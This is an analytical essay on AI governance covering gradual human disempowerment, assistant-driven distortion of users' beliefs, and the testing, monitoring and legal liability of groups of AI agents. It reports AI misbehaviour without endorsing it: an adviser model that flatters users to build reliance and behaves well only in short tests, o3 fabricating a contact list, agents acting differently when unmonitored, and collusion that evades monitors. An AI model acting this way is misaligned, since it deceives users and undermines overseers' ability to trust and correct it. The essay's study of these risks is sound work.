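A law that requires every firm to keep human review removes the advantage of dropping it. Bodkin and colleagues mention that rules already require people with certified knowledge in nuclear operations, drug manufacturing and corporate financial reporting. Similar rules for AI are harder to write because nobody fully understands how the models work.

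Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits. Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't clearly specify how much they must understand. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including this one, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. In the United States, bank regulators have long expected banks to document and test their statistical models, but the 2026 version of their guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

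A law can also require a person's involvement without ensuring that they use their judgment. If it requires only an approval, the cheapest way to comply is to have someone click a button, much like the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted. That person may take the blame for a system they can't control, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

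Liability gives firms a reason to want reviewers who catch mistakes. In the selection model, if a firm loses half its business after an accident, dropping review is unprofitable when the yearly chance of an accident is above about 18%. If compensating the people it harmed raises the total loss to three quarters of its business, that threshold falls to about 12%. There is also some evidence that responsibility changes how people check. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for a decision verified more and relied less blindly on automation. But liability does little to prevent harms that nobody can trace to the firm.

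Customers can protect human review if enough of them insist on it. If customers who make 30% of purchases buy only from firms that keep human reviewers, firms without them can never take more than 70% of the market. This is most likely to work where customers can see the person, as with a doctor or a teacher. Software buyers can't tell whether anyone read the code, and sellers have little reason to tell them if nobody did.

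An independent check could give buyers that information. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research must explain it to an outside expert without help from AI. If they can't, their company must halt any release that depends on the work until they can. If a quarter of all projects would fail, auditing 17 chosen at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Nobody has yet tried these audits at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition could lead companies to weaken them, and consider a legal requirement for all competitors the strongest protection. But a government can impose one only on companies under its jurisdiction, and in one of Critch's stories the companies move to countries with weaker requirements.

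## How institutions could stop depending on people

A law that requires human review keeps people involved in decisions only while a government is willing to enforce it. People also have influence that doesn't come from any law, because companies, governments and armies can't run without their work. An employer who treats staff badly loses them, and a ruler whose soldiers refuse to fight may lose power. If AI agents did most of that work, people would lose much of this influence even if every law stayed the same.

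*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the main argument that catastrophe could follow if institutions stop depending on people. Gradual disempowerment is people's loss of influence over what an economy, state or culture does, as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a sudden seizure of power. People have this influence either because they choose to exert it or because the economy, state or culture needs them. They can lose it even if no AI system wants power and each one does exactly what its principal asked.

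### The argument in six steps

The replies in the table come from the paper, which raises only some of the objections itself.

| Step | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but not automatically | They have also produced tyranny and genocide | Even the worst of them needed people, and those that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed |
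| 2. People keep them responsive through deliberate choices, and because they need human work and thought | Nobody knows how much the need for people matters, since no society has ever been without it | States that live on oil revenue give a partial idea |
| 3. If they need people less, people's choices and their work both lose influence | Earlier machines also took over jobs, and people found new ones | Those machines did narrow tasks, but AI may be able to do the new jobs too |
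| 4. Where they already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those results more effectively | AI can also help the regulators | Regulators may adapt more slowly than the companies they oversee |
| 5. A loss of influence in one area leads to losses in the others | Healthy institutions can correct unhealthy ones | Harmful influence travels the same way, as when tobacco companies used their money to sway governments and public opinion |
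| 6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently | People may not need power if they are comfortable | They could no longer direct resources to their own ends, and might eventually be unable to meet basic needs |

The argument depends most on its third step, which assumes that AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role, including jobs that don't exist yet. The paper gives reasons to expect this but can't demonstrate it. If people remained hard to replace in even a few essential kinds of work, they would keep some influence, and the later steps would be much less convincing.

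### Votes and strikes

People exercise explicit control on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company. Implicit influence comes from an institution's need for people, and it works even when nobody is trying to change what the institution does. A government that wants more tax revenue has a reason to build schools, because educated people tend to earn more.

Suppose a state has savings of 160 and collects 100 a month in revenue, 80 of it from taxes on wages. A general strike, in which nearly everyone stops working, would cost it 80 a month, and its savings would cover the loss for two months. If AI companies later supply most of the revenue and taxes on wages only 10, the same strike would cost it 10 a month, and the same savings would cover the loss for sixteen months. Strikers who can go three months without pay would outlast the state's savings in the first case but not in the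 second.

This affects voting too. If rulers could gain 30 a month by ignoring an election result, but people would respond with a general strike, the rulers would be worse off ignoring it if the strike cost them 80 and better off if it cost them 10. The constitution and the votes are the same in both cases. This is why Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence may matter more than explicit influence, although it is harder to notice.

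The share of revenue is only a rough measure of leverage, which depends on how hard people are to replace. In the first state, the strike would cost more than 80, because companies with no workers make little profit to tax. In the second, a few thousand engineers who keep the power stations and data centres running could cause trouble far out of proportion to their wages.

### The economy

A customer in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it. The customer can usually afford it because someone pays them to work too. As long as most income comes from work, companies have a reason to make what workers want.

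Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US economic output and labour's share at about 60%. They retrieved both figures in December 2024, so these are a baseline and don't reflect anything agents have changed since.

Neither figure would be a reliable warning sign. Consumer spending could stay at 70% while a small number of rich people account for a growing share of it. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, presumably because people become more productive at the rest, and then collapse before automation is complete.

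AI could replace people as buyers as well as workers. Software already recommends products, and agents could choose a company's suppliers and investments. Companies have reasons to prefer agents besides competitive pressure. They pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for employees but face few such costs for software.

Automation can also come sooner because people expect it. Suppose training for a profession costs $200,000 and raises a person's earnings by $20,000 a year, or $600,000 over a thirty-year career. A student who expects AI to take over after eight years would expect to get back only $160,000 and would sensibly choose something else. The profession then runs short of people, which gives employers another reason to automate it.

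The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. One is relative disempowerment, which could look like an economic boom. Suppose people receive 80 of an economy's total income of 100. Decades later, the total has grown to 10,000 and people receive 200. They have two and a half times as much to spend, but their share has fallen from 80% to 2%, and most of the economy now serves other purposes.

Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose the cost of the land, food and energy they need rises from 50 to 300 because AI companies bid for the same land and energy. An income of 200 no longer covers them, even if entertainment has become almost free.

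If the other 9,800 goes to a few owners who decide how to spend it, power has moved from many people to a few, which is a serious but more familiar problem. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that the owners themselves could then leave these decisions to AI systems that act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee.

### The state

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this need was a key reason governments became more inclusive. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had good reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. They also give the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in public education, and democracy followed about two generations later.

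Even a dictator depends on people who can refuse an order. A ruler who needs 10,000 soldiers to put down a protest has to find 10,000 who will obey, but a ruler with a fleet of armed drones that needs only 100 operators can pick the 100 most loyal. AI surveillance might also let the police stop a protest before it starts.

If AI systems drafted legislation and decided cases, laws might become so complicated that nobody could understand them without AI. A citizen who wanted to challenge a decision by one AI system would then have to rely on another to explain it.

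Under relative disempowerment, such a state might be pleasant to live in. Crime could be low and public services excellent, and elections would still take place. But politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the existing law is, so electing a new government might change very little. The disempowerment would become absolute if the state began to take away basic freedoms and nobody could stop it.

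### States that live on oil

Some governments already depend much less on their citizens' work than others. A rentier state gets its income largely from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues note that people who pay no tax tend to participate less in politics, and that the government can use the oil money to keep the army and social elites loyal.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) takes the comparison much further, claiming that most citizens of resource-rich states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and give their citizens free schooling and health care. Saudi citizens do have very little say in how their country is run, so Saudi Arabia is a better example of relative than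 of absolute disempowerment.

Norway fits the strong version of the comparison even less well. It earns a great deal from oil and gas and is a stable democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found oil in the 1960s, and it still collects substantial taxes on wages. This suggests that established institutions can survive when a state gets a large income from sources other than its people's work, which is encouraging for countries that already have independent courts and free elections.

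These countries are only a partial test of the argument. Oil revenue can replace taxpayers, but a state with oil still needs soldiers, judges and nurses, whom AI might also replace. Because the countries are few and have different histories, comparing them also can't show how much of the difference between them comes from oil.

The paper on token taxes proposes that governments tax AI while they still have an incentive to help their citizens. The tax could support people who lose their jobs. But it would also make governments depend on AI for revenue, and the paper attributes oil states' neglect of their citizens to the same kind of dependence.

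### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, values and habits as well as art and media. They compare ideas to organisms that survive by spreading from person to person. Some ideas spread because they are useful, like a good recipe, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. But a belief that ruins every community that adopts it will eventually run out of believers, which limits how much damage it can do.

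AI systems could weaken that limit because they can produce ideas, pass them on and choose which ones people see. If AI systems kept spreading an ideology, it could survive however much it harmed its human followers.

The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, can take on a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the case shows that a pattern can spread partly because it is easy for models to reproduce.

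Human culture might flourish and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are marginal within modern states even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before. In the absolute version of this loss, people can no longer understand or benefit from most of the culture around them, or AI systems manipulate people for purposes unrelated to their interests.

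*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural loss is uniquely hard to resist. People can notice that they have lost a job or a vote, but culture shapes what they want. If AI gradually changed their values, they might feel only that they wanted different things, and so see nothing to protest.

This is a good reason not to treat a lack of complaints as proof that all is well. But the theory is too strong as a general rule, because people often object to cultural change while it is happening. Many parents, for example, limit their children's time on phones. The theory is also hard to test, because values change in every generation and it would fit whether people were content or alarmed. It is more useful to check whether people's lives are getting better or worse by measures that don't depend on their approval of the change, such as health.

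### When one remedy creates another problem

If the state pays benefits to people who lose their wages, it protects their income but also gains power over them. Suppose a household that used to earn $50,000 and pay $15,000 of it in tax now receives a benefit of $35,000 instead. It has the same amount to spend, but it no longer pays tax that it could withhold from the state, and it would lose $35,000 if the state stopped paying.

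Kulveit and colleagues describe how a remedy for one problem can shift the burden elsewhere. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains more control over what they read. Giving voters more direct power over the state would counter that, but would leave policy more exposed to whatever is manipulating voters.

The household example doesn't show that benefits are a mistake, since a family with no income would be much worse off. The more easily the state can stop the payment, the more power it gains. A right that courts enforce is safer than a payment that a minister can cancel, and payments from several independent funds would be safer still. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that courts and funds face the same pressure to automate. That is plausible, but they might not all automate at the same time.

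### Whether people would resist

Jedlička objects that the paper, like Kasirzadeh's scenario, leaves out corrective feedback. He thinks it treats people as onlookers, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines two decades later.

He thinks resistance to AI could be stronger, partly because many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled and good at organising. People also tend to push back when they feel they are losing their freedom to choose. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people react so strongly to the expected arrival of very advanced AI that they change how AI develops. Predicting disempowerment could then help prevent it.

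The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they propose ways to intervene, but they say little about unions, protest movements or political parties. They reply that companies that profit from automation will use their money to influence governments and public opinion, which makes coordination harder.

Jedlička's own examples also lend some support to the argument he criticises. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. A more recent example is the Writers Guild of America, which went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. The writers had leverage because the studios still needed them. If studios could get equally good scripts from AI, a strike would cost them almost nothing. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when people have lost little and so have the least reason to resist.

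Jedlička also objects that the paper predicts much the same outcome everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government keeps tighter control over companies, so AI will probably spread at different speeds. These differences would help if countries learned from each other's mistakes. But Kulveit and colleagues, like Christiano, fear that countries that limit AI will fall behind, so the most powerful economies will be the ones where people have the least influence.

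Jedlička's critique makes a smooth, unopposed decline seem less likely, but he doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He writes that some paths may still end in disempowerment and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades.

### Ownership, votes and loyal agents

People who no longer work could still own the companies that replace them. Christiano estimates that a group can respect human values without losing much of its share of the economy, but this estimate depends on such ownership.

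Against this, Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge (2025), who points out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution even though the landowners started out far richer. Suppose a family owns 10% of an economy's wealth, all of it in land that gains 2% a year, while total wealth grows 20% a year. After twenty years the family is almost 50% richer but owns only 0.4% of the total.

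The family could avoid this by buying a share of every company, including new ones. This is a good option for people with savings, as long as new companies sell shares to the public early enough, but it does little for people who own almost nothing. Ownership also depends on the state to enforce it, so it can't fully protect people against a state that no longer responds to them.

Votes may be a more lasting source of influence than the strike example suggests. Pensioners no longer work and cost the state a lot, but politicians court them because they vote. This is strong evidence that a group can keep its influence without working. It is weaker evidence that people would keep theirs if nobody's work were needed, because pensioners have working children, and today's workers and soldiers expect to draw pensions themselves.

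Loyal agents, like the automated chief executive that Christiano and Critch argued about, could help people keep up with a world that moves too fast for them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully. But even a loyal agent needs something to offer in a negotiation. If it represents someone with no work, savings or vote, it can explain a bad deal to them but can't make the other side improve it.

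### Conversations in which an assistant takes over

Evidence on how AI affects people's control over their own lives comes mainly from individual conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "situational disempowerment", meaning that someone's beliefs are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values.

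For example, a person who wants to save a forest might ask an assistant to draft a letter to the council, then send it without noticing that it supports the developers. The researchers usually couldn't tell what a user's real values were, so they mainly measured whether a conversation could cause such a loss. They counted an actual loss only if the conversation showed signs of it, such as regret.

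| What the classifiers found | Rate | In 1.5 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | About 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | About 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | About 270 |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users sent romantic or family messages written by Claude and immediately regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". Others came to believe that people were conspiring against them after Claude agreed with their suspicions.

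In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of positive ratings than average. A company that trained its assistant only to please users could therefore make the problem worse. Ratings were well below average, however, where users had acted against their own values, probably because many noticed and regretted it. Moderate or severe potential also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

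Sharma and colleagues probably missed many cases, because people who regret following advice don't always tell the assistant. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is less precise than it sounds, because the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The study isn't fully independent, since Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and the other two authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

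Even perfect measurements of this kind wouldn't show whether society as a whole was losing influence. Suppose a woman loses her job to an agent and asks Claude to help her write to her member of parliament. The letter is accurate and says what she thinks, so the conversation has empowered her in the study's sense. But she has still lost influence if the government no longer has any reason to listen. The study also doesn't compare these conversations with the advice people get from friends, websites or horoscopes, which can be just as misleading.

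### How advice can turn into control

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how people can gradually lose the ability to ignore an AI assistant's advice. That ability is why an assistant that only gives advice seems safe. In Oberman's example, a driver checks the assistant's directions at first, stops checking because they are usually right, and after a year can't find the way alone. The driver's goals haven't changed, and no single piece of advice did any harm.

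Let *e*(*t*) be the share of decisions in which a person follows the advice in round *t*. A message can increase this reliance by an amount that depends on *g*, and reliance fades at a rate *d*:

*e*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *d*)*e*(*t*) + *g*[1 − *e*(*t*)].

The last bracket is the share of decisions the person still makes independently. Suppose a plain, useful answer has a *g* of 0, a flattering one has a *g* of 0.01, and reliance doesn't fade. The first flattering answer then raises reliance from 0 to 1%.

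The adviser in the model tries to win approval. A flattering answer is less useful, so it costs the adviser 0.1 points of approval straight away. But people who rely on an adviser also rate it more highly, so each extra percentage point of reliance earns 0.01 points in every later round. If *w* is the weight on the next round, a flattering answer at the start of a conversation with *n* rounds eventually brings in

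0.01(*w* + *w*² + … + *w*ⁿ⁻¹).

With *w* = 0.95, this comes to 0.097 points in a conversation of fifteen rounds, less than the 0.1 points the adviser loses by flattering. In sixteen rounds it comes to 0.102, so flattery gives a net gain. The adviser would therefore behave well in a short test but, with the same aim, start building reliance in a slightly longer conversation. If the conversation never ended, it would flatter the person for 64 rounds, until they followed its advice in about 47% of decisions. With *w* = 0.99, it would stop only at about 90%.

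Oberman considers two protections. The first is a fixed cap on how much of a person's behaviour the advice can affect, which limits the influence the person can lose but doesn't reverse what has already happened. If someone sells their house on bad advice, reducing the adviser's influence later won't get the house back. The second is to erase the assistant's memory so often that it has no incentive to build reliance, though a very trusting user could still follow bad advice within one short conversation. Both protections also make a helpful assistant less useful.

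The model is a proof about an imagined adviser and uses no data on real people. Nobody has measured *g* or *d* for an actual assistant. The model also assumes that people either obey the advice or ignore it. A real driver might see the suggested turn, guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The high ratings in *Who's in Charge?* fit the idea that reliance wins approval, but they don't show that one causes the other.

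Oberman says that his guarantee applies to one relationship at a time, not to society. Adding up each person's loss of control wouldn't measure the effect on society. If assistants pushed half of all voters towards one party and half towards the other, many people would lose control of their vote while the result stayed the same. If they pushed every voter a few percentage points towards the same party, each would lose very little control, but the election could go to a different party.

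### What would make the loss permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic way to get it back. Handing decisions to AI doesn't meet this standard if people can still take them back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes humanity's control as the ability to set and reset goals.

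Suppose AI agents run a country's power grid, and training enough people to replace them would take five years. The country can't manage a week without electricity, so it can't switch the agents off all at once. But it could train new operators and hand them a fifth of the grid each year, so the loss of human control can be reversed, though dependence on the agents makes this slow.

The handover could fail if nobody has the authority to order it, or if the agents or their owners can block it. People might also no longer want it, the danger that *Memetic Capture* describes. Competition between countries is another obstacle. These obstacles are serious, but people have overcome similar ones before, by forcing governments to give up power and by changing their minds about customs that once seemed natural.

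Kulveit and colleagues would reply that those recoveries were possible because the institutions still needed people. A regime could fall when it lost the support of its workers and soldiers, but one that needed neither might last indefinitely. This is the best argument that the loss could be permanent, but it is impossible to check against history because every government so far has needed people.

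Workers therefore have a much better chance of winning a legal right to an income or a public stake in AI companies while a strike would cost the state 80 than once it would cost only 10. Nobody knows how long such rights would last after workers lost the leverage that won them. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, but write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

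## Detecting group harms and deciding who is responsible

People can stop a harm while they still have the influence to do so, but only if someone notices it and someone is held responsible for it. Both are hard when many agents cause the harm together.

Testing agents one at a time doesn't reveal emergent harm. Twenty agents that each send 8 requests a second will crash a server that can handle 100, even though each agent would pass a test by itself.

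### What a group test would need

The agents in a test should be as varied as the agents they will meet in real use. A cartel among copies of one model may collapse once a seller uses a model that refuses to join, as GPT-5.5 did in the vending machine tests. But a company can't easily get its competitors' agents, with their instructions and tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests building stand-ins for them. The results then depend on how well the company guesses what its competitors have built. Joint tests with everyone's real agents would be more accurate, but the companies would have to agree to take part.

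Tests also need to run for a long time. An agent might deal honestly for many rounds to build trust and then cheat when the stakes are highest, and a short test would record only the honest rounds. Errors also take time to spread. In 2025, agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent looked for the list and created an empty file with its name. Agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Testing each agent's answers on the first day might have caught the invention, but not the days of wasted work that followed.

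Realistic stakes matter in tests because some agents behave differently when they think they are in a simulation. Reid and colleagues describe tests that compare an agent's behavior when only one statement in its instructions changes, such as whether anyone is monitoring it. An agent that recognizes that the statement is false would still pass. Tests with real accounts and money would be more convincing but also more dangerous, since the attack on Hugging Face began during a test.

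Finally, testers need to measure the agents' combined effects, such as the total load on a server or the price customers pay. They can also plant a fault, such as a corrupted message, and watch what the group does with it. If one false invoice leads to twelve wrong payments, the group has amplified the error, even if most of the agents correctly processed the information they received.

Testing groups of agents takes many runs. With ten kinds of agent, there are 2,002 possible groups of five. If a dangerous interaction appears in 1% of a group's runs, testers need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once, so testing every group would take about 600,000 runs. Starting with a few agents and adding more, as Reid and colleagues recommend, reduces the number of runs but may miss the one group that fails. The results also go out of date, since a booking agent that did well against a handful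 of competitors may face dozens six months later.

A group of agents that passes a test may still cause harm outside it. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that making a group safe doesn't guarantee good results once it interacts with people and institutions that were not part of the test.

### What developers test

Developers publish many of their safety tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anderson wrote in late August 2026 that these cards contained very little about groups of agents. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 had some basic tests of what groups of agents can do, and the only other multi-agent test in any card was Vending-Bench Arena.

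The Arena meets two of the requirements for a good group test because it mixes models and has long runs. But it has only a few sellers and covers only competition, so it can't show what happens when a thousand agents that are supposed to work separately find a way to communicate.

Companies do more research on groups of agents than they report in their system cards. Anthropic, for example, published its experiments on sabotage and price-fixing in a separate report. But such research gives less protection than a test that a model must pass before release.

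### One organisation or several

The possible measures depend on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that all belong to one organisation, agents of several organisations that have agreed on shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common rules.

| Measure | One organisation | Several with shared rules | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of whom an agent acts for | The organisation keeps them itself | Members use a shared register | Some agents follow voluntary standards |
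| Monitoring the whole group | It can read all its own logs | An operator combines data from members | Nobody can see the whole group |
| Limits and halts | It can stop any agent | An operator can slow or suspend agents | Each company can stop only its own |
| Group tests | It can copy the whole system | Members can test their agents together | Companies have to guess whom their agents will meet |
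| Varied suppliers | It can choose a mix | Members have to disclose which models they use | Nobody can check the mix |

A company may be wrong about which column it is in. For example, a company that builds a customer service agent to talk to people no longer controls every agent involved if a customer sends their own agent to talk to it.

The report offers these measures as options but doesn't test them. It describes current practice based on conversations with a selection of companies, which rarely connected their agents on purpose. Most evidence on whether the measures work therefore comes from elsewhere, often from systems without AI.

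### Records and monitoring

An agent record gives every running agent its own identity, links it to a principal, and logs what it did and with whose permission. The permission has to be up to date. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises an agent to spend $20,000 and lowers the limit to $10,000 during a multi-day negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a purchase above the new limit.

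Records also make other measures work. If a server allows each agent 5 requests per second, a firm can register another agent and send 10, unless the server's operator knows that both belong to the same firm. This worry is realistic because on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each.

The technology to keep such records within one organisation already exists. The open internet has technical standards but no widely trusted body that issues identities to agents. Let's Encrypt, a free service, solved a similar problem for secure websites, but agents have no equivalent. Checking who owns each agent would also reduce people's anonymity.

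Monitoring a whole population of agents means comparing their behavior, for example to find sellers whose prices always rise together. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that checking agents one at a time fails when somebody splits a harmful task among several of them. He knows of no current monitoring method that checks agents any other way.

Monitoring a population can produce many false alarms. Suppose sellers collude in 10 of a marketplace's 1,000 product categories. A monitor that detects 90% of the collusion and wrongly flags 5% of the honest categories raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. Prices also rise together without collusion when wholesale costs go up. An alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate sellers but a poor reason to suspend them automatically, as a marketplace does in one of the Australian report's examples.

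Monitoring also requires companies to share data they may prefer to keep secret, and somebody has to pay for the analysis. If developers use the monitor's findings to train their agents, the agents may learn to hide collusion rather than avoid it.

### Limits and automatic halts

The server's operator could prevent the crash by limiting each of the twenty firms to 5 requests a second, for a total of 100. But if ten firms are idle, half the server's capacity goes unused while the others wait. Letting firms sell their unused share would help.

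Good evidence for limits comes from people who share fisheries, pastures and water. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities can preserve such resources for a long time if they monitor use, enforce quotas and punish repeated violations more severely. Voluntary restraint alone is less likely to work when firms compete.

Automatic halts stop activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index during most of the trading day stops share trading for 15 minutes. A halt gives people time to check what is happening. In the 2010 crash, prices began to recover just after a halt. But a badly designed halt can make things worse. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they ended trading early on two days. Traders who expected a halt had a reason to sell before it came.

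Agents could rush to beat a threshold in the same way, and much faster. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping thresholds secret so that agents can't exploit them. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the operator treats everyone equally.

Restarting can also be a problem. If the twenty agents keep producing 160 requests a second during a ten-second halt, 1,600 requests are waiting when the server restarts. The server needs sixteen seconds to process them, even if no new ones arrive. The operator therefore has to let the agents back in gradually or make them drop old requests.

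Whether a pause is worth its cost depends on what it interrupts. If a pause costs $10,000 and a crash costs $1 million, the operator gains from pausing as long as more than one pause in a hundred prevents a crash. The calculation would be very different for agents that manage hospital equipment. When a failure spreads across several platforms, no single operator can stop it, and it is unclear whether an operator that tried would be liable for the business it interrupted.

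### Incident reports and varied suppliers

Companies that share incident reports can find problems that none of them would recognise alone. If a malicious instruction spreads through agents at fifty companies, each company may see only one strange request. Public incident databases mostly contain failures that have already become news, not the smaller ones that companies discover internally.

Companies have little reason to report such failures if doing so invites lawsuits and bad publicity. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and under certain conditions they avoid a penalty. A similar system for agents would encourage honest reporting, but people harmed by an incident might never learn about it.

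Using several suppliers reduces the risk that all agents fail at once, but it doesn't stop errors from spreading between them. For example, agents from more than one company searched for the invented contact list. Using several suppliers therefore helps much more against faults in one supplier's model than against a false claim that all the models accept.

### Twenty firms and one server

Suppose twenty firms each send a server 8 requests a second, the server crashes, and its users lose $1 million. Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant. If any one firm had sent nothing, the server would still have received 152 requests a second, enough to crash it. Under this test, then, no firm caused the crash, although together they did.

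Perfect records don't help, because everyone already knows who sent what. Reid and colleagues point out that such cases have no decisive step, and one can only attribute the harm to the whole group.

Some courts and legal scholars have moved beyond the simple test. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), the UK Supreme Court imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. It considered it appropriate to describe each person's involvement as a cause. The server example is almost the same, since 13 firms are enough to overload it. However, the case was about insurance, not who has to compensate a victim. In the United States, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, takes a similar approach to people who carelessly push a car off a mountain together.

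Proving that a firm was careless may be harder. Sending 8 requests to a server that can handle 100 isn't obviously dangerous, unlike pushing a bus towards a cliff. Großmann notes that negligence law judges an action by what someone could have known at the time. A firm that couldn't see the other firms' traffic has a good defence, at least until the server starts sending warnings.

### Who could pay

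If a court held all twenty firms liable, it would still have to divide the damages among them. The table compares two ways of dividing damages and a third option, placing a duty on whoever runs the server.

| Rule | If everyone can pay | If fifteen firms are bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | Users can claim the full $1 million from any firm, which can then recover $50,000 from each of the others | The other five pay $200,000 each |
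| Liability by share | Each firm pays $50,000 | The other five pay $50,000 each, and users get only $250,000 |
| Duty on the operator | The operator pays $1 million if it should have limited the load | The operator still pays $1 million |

Of the rules that make the firms pay, joint liability protects the victims best, but it can be very harsh on a firm that sent only 5% of the requests. It also encourages victims to sue the richest firm rather than the most careless one.

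Liability by share comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell sued several drug companies over DES, which her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage and which could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it. Many companies had made DES, and she couldn't find out which one had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court allowed her to claim from each company according to its share of the market, unless the company proved that it couldn't have made the drug her mother took.

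A court would have to extend *Sindell* considerably to cover the server case. One company in *Sindell* had probably supplied the drug, but nobody knew which. With the server, everyone knows what each firm did, but no single firm's requests changed the outcome.

A good reason to divide liability by share is that it can discourage overload even when no single firm can prevent it. Suppose nineteen firms each send 8 requests to a server, and one more firm can send either 4 or 8. The server crashes either way. If firms pay in proportion to their requests, the last firm pays about $26,000 for sending 4 and $50,000 for sending 8, so it will send only 4 unless the extra requests are worth more than about $24,000 to it.

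This works because requests are easy to count. It is much less clear how to calculate a firm's share of responsibility for a false rumour that thousands of agents repeated, or for a decline in public trust.

A duty on the operator avoids much of the difficulty. The operator can see the total load, and the usual causation test works again, because a limit of 5 requests per firm would have prevented the crash. The limit also makes fault easier to prove, since a firm that deliberately gets around it can no longer claim it knew of no danger. For a shared system with a clear owner, this seems the best of the three rules.

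The duty also has drawbacks. An operator that fears lawsuits may set limits too low or exclude small firms. Organisations that have agreed on rules can avoid some disputes by deciding in advance who pays for what. On the open internet, there may be no operator to sue.

### What the law covers

No major law in the European Union, California or New York deals clearly with twenty careful firms whose AI agents together crash one server. The European Commission proposed special rules on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is more useful. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims don't have to prove that the producer was careless, but they normally have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage.

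The directive partly covers harm from products interacting. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. If several producers are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. An agent that keeps resending requests to a struggling server might count as defective, but one that steadily sends 8 requests as intended probably wouldn't. The directive covers injury, property damage and some data loss, but not lost sales or high prices.

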